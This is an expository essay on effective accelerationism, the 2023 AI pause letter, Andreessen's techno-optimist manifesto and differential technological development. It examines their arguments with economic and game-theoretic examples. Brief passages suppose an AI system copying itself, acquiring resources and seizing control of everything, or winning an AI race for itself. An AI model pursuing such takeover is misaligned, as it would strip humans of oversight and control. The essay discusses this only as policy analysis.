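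The bound is flawed even as a limit on growth. Kolchinsky shows that a replicator cannot both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual. If it did, the entropy produced per copy would have to rise without limit as the population grew. Real organisms die by breaking down into waste, a separate process with no universal link to copying. If the actual death rate of *E. coli* bacteria replaces δ, the bound requires only 7.6 units of entropy per division, while the bacterium produces about 330 billion.

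The second premise, that evolution is a special case of dissipation, is not much stronger than the first. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, which they can do by using less energy as well as by using more. The efficiency of *E. coli* impressed England, who estimated in 2012 that it gives off less than three times the minimum heat that physics allows. He also warned that physicists cannot attribute more agency to the atoms of a bacterium than to those of the sugar it eats, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a will of the universe.

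In 2026 Verdon told Manifold that progress is inevitable because it follows from a generalised second law of thermodynamics. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some people consider such a law unnecessary, because standard thermodynamics already handles systems that exchange energy with their surroundings. Either version of the law rules out some changes but does not determine which of the others will happen. Both allow a thriving city and a burning forest, for example, since each turns free energy into entropy.

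### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The fourth premise relies on a theorem that the British statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The *Notes* present it as the claim that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, meaning how widely fitness differs between individuals. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that natural selection causes, and it sets that part equal to the additive genetic variance, the variance that comes from the separate effects of inherited genes. As George Price explained in 1972, the theorem leaves out changes in the environment, including the improvement of rivals. Average fitness can therefore stay flat or fall even when the theorem holds exactly.

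A version of the theorem does apply to markets. The economist Stan Metcalfe used one in the 1990s to analyse competing firms. Suppose two firms start at the same size, one always grows by 2% a year and the other by 10%, and neither changes its methods. Their average growth rate, weighted by size, then rises at a rate equal to the variance in their growth rates.

| Year | Faster firm's share of the market | Average growth | Yearly rise in average growth |
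|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0% | 0.16 points |
| 25 | 88% | 9.0% | 0.07 points |
| 50 | 98% | 9.9% | 0.01 points |

Variety speeds up improvement in this example, as Verdon and Bayeslord say, but selection also uses it up, and after 50 years almost none is left. New firms and new ideas can replace it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. "Fitness" here means only growth, so the faster firm might lead because its product is better or because it dumps its waste in a river. The third premise has the same weakness. Capitalism may process information as an intelligence does, but it allocates resources by profit, and in the energy models of Acemoglu and colleagues, profit kept scientists working on dirty technology.

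The case for variety is also compatible with government action. Stirling wanted governments to support variety, and competition law can protect it by stopping one firm from buying all its rivals. The other half of the fourth premise, that central controllers know too little, is an older and stronger argument that does not depend on Fisher's theorem.

If one AI system could copy itself, improve itself and acquire resources faster than any other, unrestricted competition could end in lock-in, with that system in control of everything. That outcome would satisfy the first three premises of the argument but destroy the variety valued in the fourth. Verdon and Bayeslord do not address this possibility directly. They dismiss the related fear that a "zombie" intelligence without consciousness might take over, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete it. But they offer no evidence that consciousness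 helps replication, and neither of the two replicators England studied, a bacterium and a strand of RNA, is generally thought to be conscious.

On Manifold, Hsu raised a milder form of the worry with Verdon, suggesting that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as possible if they could reduce the risk of a disaster for humanity. Verdon replied that this trade is impossible because the largest gains also come from rare and unpredictable events. He pointed to investors, who must take risks for their wealth to compound. He is largely right about start-ups, since an investor in 100 companies can lose the whole stake in 90 and still profit from the other ten. But humanity cannot spread the risk of its own extinction in this way, and selection cannot operate after a failure that leaves no survivors.

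*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) applies a similar argument to energy. Accelerationists reply that a superintelligence would calculate its own safety margins. The paper counters that such margins are based on past experience, and that a civilisation running close to the planet's limits would lack the slack to survive a surprise. However, it also calls stagnation a fatal fragility.

### From what happens to what people should do

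Even if every claim about nature and markets were true, the fifth premise would not follow from them. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers slip from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Verdon and Bayeslord can get from "the universe favours growth" to "people should promote growth" only by adding that people should promote whatever the universe favours. In a comment under the *Notes*, a reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. His refusal would be monstrous even if his ecology were accurate.

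Physics can be used to support different ethics. In 1912 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed a "thermodynamic imperative", which *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes, to treasure free energy and not waste it. Verdon and Bayeslord are inconsistent about the goal. They begin by claiming that nature favours turning free energy into entropy, but then describe the "will of the universe" as converting free energy into utility. Utility is what people already wanted, and thermodynamics does not define it.

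The choice of goal affects practical judgments, such as whether charity is worthwhile. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, Verdon called charity a waste because, unlike a corporation, it does not sustain itself and grow. Someone who cares about the recipients would first ask whether the money helped them.

Verdon's best reply is that every ethic needs a starting point and that his is less biased. He told Manifold that effective altruists often try to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, which could lead to drugs and slot machines. He sees pain as only a noisy signal that survival is in danger, so he thinks people should measure survival directly, using the free energy that a civilisation captures. He compares critics who find this inhuman to the people who yelled at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre. A civilisation devoted to pleasure alone does sound grim. But a telescope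 could check Galileo's claim about the planets, whereas no instrument can show that suffering matters only as a signal, even if that is why animals evolved to feel it.

Verdon has another argument, which he sums up as "accelerate or die". Anyone who wants their genes, ideas or community to last has a reason to keep up, because otherwise they will lose to those who do. This argument avoids Hume's problem because it starts from a goal that people already have, not from a will of the universe. Its conclusion therefore depends on what a person wants to preserve. Verdon concedes that anything that changes quickly loses its resemblance to what it was, so a person who wants human beings to last could agree with him about competition and still oppose a race that ends with machines in their place.

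### Inevitability and the fear of central power

Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects to "accelerate or die" as a false choice that subordinates human dignity to a supposedly inevitable technology. Accelerationists reply that the choice comes from competition and not from them. On Manifold, Hsu imagined a world in which one region slows AI down and another lets it rip. The second region comes to dominate, so a slowdown works only if it covers everyone. Hsu and Verdon then argue in three steps:

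- Controlling dangerous AI requires stopping every group that might build it.
- Only something like a world government could do that.
- Whoever ran that government would control the most powerful technology on Earth, and could use it to rule everyone else.

Verdon thinks most people who fear AI mean well, but he worries that concentrated power attracts people who do not, and that whoever corrupts the centre of a hierarchy controls all of it. He describes a regime that bans private AI and uses its own AI to manufacture consent, leaving democracy as an illusion. This is the most persuasive part of the e/acc case. A reader who rejects the thermodynamics and the first three premises can still fear a state that holds the only powerful AI.

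The argument is weakest at its first step, where Verdon assumes that enforcement would have to reach "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement. If only very large clusters of specialised chips can train the most dangerous models, governments could monitor those clusters without monitoring individuals. His assumption becomes more realistic as training becomes cheaper. Controls could also rest on agreements between states, although he expects both America and China to secretly break a deal to pause.

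The fear of a world government is also hard to reconcile with the claim that resistance is futile. Verdon says that nobody can stop progress, but he also warns of a regime that would stifle it until an asteroid wiped everyone out. If such a regime is possible, progress is not inevitable. He sometimes makes the milder claim that people can affect how much suffering occurs along the way, which is easier to defend but implies that people have choices about how progress happens.

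He also believes that fearing something can bring it about, an effect he calls hyperstition. In his account, AI safety advocates described human-level AI so vividly that company founders set out to build it. That may be true of some founders, but it wouldn't mean the danger is imaginary. Accelerationists who describe superintelligence with enthusiasm could also have the same effect.

### The movement in 2026

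Verdon has softened some of his views. He told Manifold that he once wanted pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a society, few instructions should come down from it, and he gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which makes one choice for the whole economy. He accepts that some AI regulation might eventually make sense, though he prefers none for now. He considers a wide gap in AI capability between companies or countries the greatest danger. To address it, he proposes open-source models, support for smaller laboratories, and a right to own computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms.

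This is a significant change of emphasis from the *Notes*, which proposed leaving the market to adapt by itself. Verdon now wants people to act deliberately to keep AI capabilities evenly spread, so he too wants to influence the direction of technology. He has also added efficiency to growth as a goal. He now describes the ultimate good as a civilisation's total intelligence, which is the power it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Extropic is working on increasing intelligence per watt. A more efficient chip dissipates less energy for the same computation, so this goal is closer to Ostwald's principle of not wasting energy than to the original praise of entropy.

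The members have never agreed on politics. The New Atlantis describes an informal Twitter poll in which they split about evenly between left and right. They agree more on what they oppose, although both founders said early on that they supported alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human welfare. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering" and complained about posts that claimed otherwise.

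Supporters of effective accelerationism differ most over whether machines should succeed human beings. Even in 2022, only "parts of e/acc", Verdon among them, described themselves as post-humanists. Studio Dirt describes a version of e/acc that seeks to steward human consciousness and whatever consciousness comes after it. Replacing humanity is hardly what attracts investors such as Marc Andreessen, who adopted the label and whose 2023 manifesto promises abundance for people.

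Verdon expects that some people will stay as they are and gradually die out, that others will redesign their genes with help from AI or merge with machines, and that some minds will be wholly artificial. He says he is at peace with all of these outcomes, hopes for a symbiosis, and wants human culture and machines to adapt to each other's survival. Hsu goes further and says that something will have gone very badly wrong if an "ape-like thing" still runs the world in the far future.

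The philosopher Vincent Lê argues in *The No-Human Future*, published in June 2026, that accelerationists who expect technology to lead humanity toward paradise have misread the idea. In Land's account, nothing makes acceleration stop at the point where it suits people. Verdon accepts much of that account, including the claim that capitalism is a kind of artificial intelligence, but thinks trade can align the interests of people and machines as it now aligns those of strangers. Trade aligns interests only while each side has something the other wants, and Verdon has not explained what people would offer machines that surpass them at everything.

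## The pause letter and the techno-optimist manifesto, 2023

Effective accelerationists opposed people who feared AI, but in 2022 few of those people were publicly asking anyone to slow down. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thought they had dismissed the idea without much argument. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that people worried about extinction had spent some fifteen years on the wildly ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet considered it too ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. Her first guess was that slowing AI was "probably" right, and she wanted people to judge both projects by the same standard of ambition.

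Grace counted several measures as slowing dangerous AI, including cutting funding for the whole field, halting particular kinds of system until someone can show they are safe, and moving researchers from riskier projects to safer ones. Moving researchers changes the direction of AI development as much as its speed. She also denied that restraint is unusual. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her example shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and that many people may die in the meantime.

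### What the letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), eight days later. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

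Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The rules were meant to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Existing products would stay on the market, and research on less powerful systems could continue.

Much of the letter was about direction. The signatories wanted researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate, more secure and easier to interpret. They also asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on AI-generated material, government tracking of large stocks of compute, and public money for safety research. A government could have adopted all of these without a pause, but people argued about the pause instead.

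The first signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected AI researchers, signed the same day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*. The list eventually reached 31,810 names. Some early signatures were false, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeats a report that they included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute said it had not been ready to check signatures when someone shared the letter. The institute's links to Musk also drew suspicion, since his foundation had given it about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor.

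The threshold was vague. Answering critics in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested measuring a model's power by the total compute used to train it. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders did not know where the threshold was. Better training methods would also let a company build a stronger model with the same compute, so any fixed compute limit would gradually allow more dangerous systems.

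No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it could perhaps have met the request for a while without changing its plans. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

The letter had more effect on discussion. Within days, a campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO responded by urging governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not call for a slowdown. In October, President Biden ordered companies to report very large training runs. This was a partial step toward the tracking of compute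 that the signatories had wanted, though it is unknown how much the letter contributed. By 2025, the institute itself had gone further and was seeking a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Whether a pause would cause a jump

A common technical objection to a pause concerns compute overhang, the gap between the compute companies could use for training and the compute they have used. If a pause stops large training runs but not chip production, the gap widens. When the pause ends, somebody can train a much larger model than any before, and capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. Grace's list of objections she had heard includes a version of this one, that faster work now makes later progress smoother and that smoothness matters more than extra time.

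The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause and on what companies do with their money. Suppose that without a pause the compute in the largest training run would grow fourfold a year, and that chip performance at a given price improves by 40% a year. The table shows how large the first run after the pause would be relative to the last run before it.

| Length of pause | Companies buy chips as before | Spending on chips stays flat |
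|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 2.7 times |

The rates are illustrative, but they suggest that the objection is weak against a six-month pause. Compute would have doubled in those months anyway, so the pause would replace a gradual doubling with a sudden one. After a three-year pause with continued buying, the jump would be far larger, and testers would have seen none of the models in between. Researchers could also improve their methods on small models throughout the pause, which would increase every figure in the table.

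Limiting how quickly training runs may grow after a pause would remove most of the jump. The signatories quoted and endorsed an OpenAI statement that proposed such a limit, saying that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to slow the growth of compute. But they then asked for a full stop, without explaining how companies should start again.

It is harder to tell how much safety researchers can learn without newer models. If they learn mostly by studying each new system, some of the time in a pause would be wasted, but they would benefit from a pause if they already had years of unfinished work on existing systems. There was plenty of unfinished work in 2023, since nobody could reliably explain why GPT-4 produced the answers it did, but that does not show how long the useful work would have lasted.

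### Whether rivals would stop

In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis argued that the request was unfair to OpenAI, because it set the limit at GPT-4, OpenAI's best product, and gave everyone else time to improve theirs. The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. This does not quite answer Spinellis, because a company slightly behind OpenAI could have used the six months to reach GPT-4's level, even if it could not legally or honourably go beyond it.

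Others feared that a rival would ignore the pause. Grace used simple games to test whether that fear justifies racing. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building uses up 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 units. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes 10 units from the other. The first player's average results are as follows.

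| First player's choice | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by building if it expects the rival to build and holding back if it expects the rival to hold back. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, building is better whatever the rival does.

With these payoffs, building is always better if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and holding back is always better if it is above 90%. Between those limits, each player should copy the other. Grace cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%, which would make the situation an arms race. However, a loss of 10 units is oddly small for extinction when a whole AI project takes 1 unit. If each player instead loses 100 units in a catastrophe, the lower limit falls to about 8%, while the upper limit stays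 at 90%, because a player who holds back still suffers any catastrophe the rival causes.

A player who believes the risk is around 10% would therefore be glad to stop if the rival stopped, but would build if the rival built. The game also assumes that two builders are no more dangerous than one. If racing makes both careless, joining becomes less attractive.

In another of Grace's models, the players choose how much effort to put into safety, and half the benefit of one player's safety work reaches the other. In one of her examples, the careful player should put everything into safety, even though the conditions seem to clearly favor racing. Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, while the rival ignores safety and would sometimes misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety roughly halves the 14% chance of a bad outcome,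 whereas letting the rival win for certain, instead of half the time, adds only a few percentage points of risk. Grace said that she had made up the numbers and that the models probably weren't very good, but they are good enough to show that "the other side will build it anyway" does not settle what to do.

Grace (2023) later put the point more simply in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, arguing that the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself.

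None of this justifies a pause by only one company, unless that company believes the danger is extreme or expects its safety work to help its rivals. The institute wanted every major developer to pause and others to be able to check that they had. A player who copies the other has to know what the other is doing, and in March 2023 nobody had a system for checking.

### What the time was for

The institute admitted that its six governance measures would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months. It hoped the pause would get rival companies to coordinate and give politicians a reason to act. It did not publish its fuller policy recommendations until 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter. The signatories set no test for ending the pause. If they were serious about the standard of safety beyond reasonable doubt, the pause would have become indefinite, because no company could have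 met that standard in half a year. Otherwise, training would have resumed with the main problem unsolved.

The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists there agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after halting some of the work. Research then resumed and biotechnology flourished. But the biologists had an easier task, because they had particular experiments to prohibit and could rely on physical containment, and few of them had investors waiting for a product.

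Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as *Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

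The institute replied that it also cared about discrimination and misinformation and had supported laws against them. This was a fair description of its work, and the signatories had also warned about propaganda and lost jobs. But a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have left every existing system in use, along with the harms those systems were already causing. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the industry to change direction, and slowing it down would not have done that.

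### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape, the browser company, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded to the alarm about AI in June 2023. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he told an interviewer a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowed an idea about Baptists and bootleggers that the economist Bruce Yandle had named forty years earlier. When America banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally.

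Andreessen thought the campaign for AI regulation had the same two groups. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and free, openly published models. In his account the bootleggers win, because they understand how rules get written. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers sold as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", though the same banks are now much larger.

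The theory fits some proposals better than others. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A large company can easily afford lawyers and safety auditors for a licence application, but a start-up may not, so a critic could reasonably suspect the motives of a market leader who asks for licensing. The pause fits the theory badly because it would have stopped the leader first, and any commercial benefit would have gone to the laggards Spinellis complained about.

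A bootlegger's profit also does not make a law wrong. Andreessen conceded that the Baptists can be right and that people should judge their arguments on the merits. The theory applies to opponents of regulation as well. His firm, a16z, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME, and stood to gain if governments did not regulate them. The firm has since used the same theory to explain why it built a political programme, which it presents as a defence of new companies against established ones.

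Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a machine can do damage in pursuit of a task without being alive or wanting anything, just as a chess program can take its opponent's queen. He made a stronger point when he asked what evidence would prove the pessimists wrong and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone, since nobody had an agreed test in 2023.

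Andreessen fully accepted one risk, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed that governments and companies work together on a major effort to use AI for defence against cyberattacks and disease. He also wanted the West to beat China to dominance in AI. Both are opinions about direction, since they concern what people should build and who should have it first. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asked who would organise all this defensive work if the government was supposed to stay out of the way.

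### The argument of the manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, leaves out most of those qualifications. It is about technology in general and consists of about 5,200 words of short declarations, most of which begin "We believe".

Andreessen argues that everything good comes from growth, and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he considers technology the only permanent source. He thinks free markets are the best way to organise it, because knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers, and prices collect that knowledge better than any central planner could. He also claims that about 98% of the value inventors create goes to everyone else.

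Andreessen, borrowing from Nick Land, calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine. Lower prices leave people with money to spend on new things, which pays for more invention. Andreessen says this machine works for people, whereas Land expected it to leave humanity behind. Andreessen expects AI and abundant energy to speed it up, and he explicitly endorses accelerationism as the deliberate effort to keep it going. He argues that slowing AI will cause deaths from disease and car crashes that it could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

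Andreessen's list of enemies follows from this. He says they are bad ideas, not bad people. They include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, "trust and safety", risk management and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. They also include monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, so he is not simply defending big business. He claims that the precautionary principle began as a way to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the 1970s, where air pollution was a leading concern.

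The claim about growth is well supported. The economist Robert Solow estimated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949. The world's population was rising by tens of millions a year, so Andreessen was wrong to suggest that it may already be shrinking, but his argument doesn't depend on that point.

Andreessen's claim about markets is right, except that prices don't reflect harms that nobody pays for. No planner could have matched what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs, and evidence from car patents suggests that inventors respond to prices as he would expect.

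### What Nordhaus measured

The 98% comes from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. Andreessen's June essay links to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the 2004 paper in which Nordhaus asked how much of the benefit of new technology ends up as extra profit for innovating firms. In a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction, which he estimated at about 2.2% for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

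The 2.2% figure follows from Nordhaus's estimates that innovators at first keep about 7% of the yearly gain from an innovation and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy them. The gain itself lasts. At a discount rate of about 9% a year, a gain of $1 a year is worth $11.11 today, and the innovator's shrinking share of it is worth 24 cents, or about 2.2%.

Andreessen therefore quotes the figure correctly, but it is an average for a whole economy over half a century and does not give the share for any one technology. The figure also depends on what one counts. Bloom and colleagues cite an estimate that firms keep about a quarter of what their research returns to society. Nordhaus's share is much smaller partly because he counted only profits above the normal return on investment.

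Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". That holds only if the benefits exceed the harms, and the productivity gains in Nordhaus's calculation exclude most pollution and any future disaster. An inventor who keeps 2% of the benefits may also bear only 2% of the damage. Such a small share also supports the usual case for public research funding. The manifesto lists Nordhaus among its "patron saints", yet he won his Nobel Prize for work on the economics of climate change and has long argued for a carbon tax.

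### The premise that all technologies are alike

Most of what Andreessen says about the past concerns technology as a whole, but the 2023 dispute was about one kind, frontier AI. He can infer a duty not to slow frontier AI from the past benefits of technology only if he also assumes that AI resembles the average technology. Suppose 99 inventions are each worth 1 unit to society and one more does 50 units of damage. The average invention is still worth 0.49 units, so an optimist about technology in general would be right, but society would still be better off without the harmful one.

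Andreessen distinguishes between technologies when he discusses specific ones. He wants 1,000 nuclear power stations, ranks intelligence and energy above everything else, and in June feared AI in the hands of the Chinese government. Someone could agree with all of these positions and still think the next big AI training run is a bad idea.

He partly answers this by claiming that technology can solve any material problem, including those it creates. He lists starvation, darkness and pandemics, and the inventions that dealt with them. In each case, people had suffered from the problem for centuries and survived to fix it. These examples don't guarantee that a remedy will arrive in time if the first serious accident leaves no survivors.

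The charge of murder depends on the same premise. Delay can certainly lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. But cutting the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives on average, counting only people now alive, and economists have since built formal models of that trade-off. A six-month pause in training is also unlikely to delay every medical use by six months, since hospitals take years to adopt existing models. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked who wants to slow AI down in medicine.

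### How people replied

Several critics agreed with Andreessen about technology but thought he had imagined his opponents. 404 Media accused him of fighting a straw man, since most people like technology in the abstract. The economist Joshua Gans wrote that he liked technology too but had never felt the need to write it a love letter. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* accepted that progress is good but complained that the manifesto's absolutist style leaves no room for disagreement or fact-checking. Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) called the text a religious catechism because of its repeated "We believe". Ezra Klein described its politics as "reactionary futurism" in the New York Times. The political scientist Dave Karpf complained that Silicon Valley had been preaching much the same thing since the 1990s.

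The manifesto's defenders disagreed about its purpose. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* took it as a real manifesto, meant to rally believers and provoke opponents into revealing themselves. On that reading, demanding balance misses the point, and nobody should expect the text to win an argument. Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defended it as economics. That defence works well for the claims about growth and competition, but not for the claim that no technology should slow down, which is not a finding of economics.

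The most useful reply on the economics came from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had been criticising techno-optimism before the manifesto appeared. In MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?*, Acemoglu argues that throughout history deliberate decisions have affected who gained and lost from a technology, and whether it brought shared prosperity. Andreessen believes that markets spread the gains without anyone having to decide. He offers 300 years of rising wages as proof, but those centuries also included trade unions, public schools and labour laws, so we cannot tell from them what markets would have done alone.

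Andreessen answered friendly questions more readily than hostile ones. That October, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) took questions from Twitter users on their firm's podcast. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, Andreessen permanently blocked him, according to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen had answered a few objections in advance. He granted that machines take some decisions away from people, but thought the freedom that comes with abundance outweighs the loss. He also denied being a utopian, and saw no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable.

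Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a debate often split between people who want AI paused or heavily restricted and optimists who oppose limits on innovation. That description leaves out the signatories' requests for safer designs and Andreessen's plan for defensive AI, which have a good deal in common. In his November reply to the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin took up the neglected question of which technologies people should accelerate.

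On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back with a mostly new board. The known evidence points mainly to a loss of trust, though many people saw a battle between cautious directors and a chief executive in a hurry, partly because some of the directors had links to effective altruism. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had withheld information and given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety procedures. Her complaint involved safety, but it was that the board could not find out what the company was doing, which would have been a problem at any speed. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI also found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that neither product safety nor the pace of development had caused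 the dismissal.

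## Putting protective technology first, from 2002 to defensive acceleration

When Buterin asked in November 2023 which technologies people should speed up, the question was already 21 years old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) reached it in *Existential Risks* by asking what a ban can achieve. He thought governments probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that some people break may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little cheating does little damage, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could kill everyone.

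Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast each technology develops, and possibly the order in which technologies arrive. His policy, which he called differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, he argued that governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as they can.

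People can accept this principle and still disagree about what to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence could help build defences against self-copying machines, while those machines would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also favoured surveillance technology because it makes rules easier to enforce. Many people who now cite his principle want superintelligence to come later, and Buterin counts surveillance among the dangers. Bostrom even wanted powerful states to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to regulate a world-ending technology. Buterin's version is largely an attempt to avoid relying on that kind of power.

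### Making a technology safer, defending against it or replacing it

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a method for research funders and regulators. A funder looks at many technologies together and asks which of them could reduce the risks of another if it came sooner. One of the co-authors, Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter based on the paper, gives examples of each class of risk-reducing technology:

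- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust, and electronic locks stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and limit the harm. Seat belts and airbags protect people without changing how a car drives.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, and safer chemicals replaced the ones that were destroying the ozone layer.

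The classes have different weak points. A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever owns the dangerous one. The American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, installed them slowly and may have set the codes to all zeros. A substitute has to become cheap enough for people to want it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. But somebody had to buy the expensive early panels. Governments and enthusiasts bought them for decades, first because they feared oil would run out and later because of climate change.

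Sandberg also reviews attempts to stop technologies. Bans tend to succeed when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and valuable. The United States tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but failed because code crosses borders so easily. Frontier AI has features of both groups, since companies train it in very large facilities but demand for it is widespread.

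The number of actors also matters. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective work. If 20 funders each have only a 5% chance of backing an unfashionable but useful vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 64%. Preventing a technology takes agreement among everyone who could build it, because a single willing funder is enough to start one.

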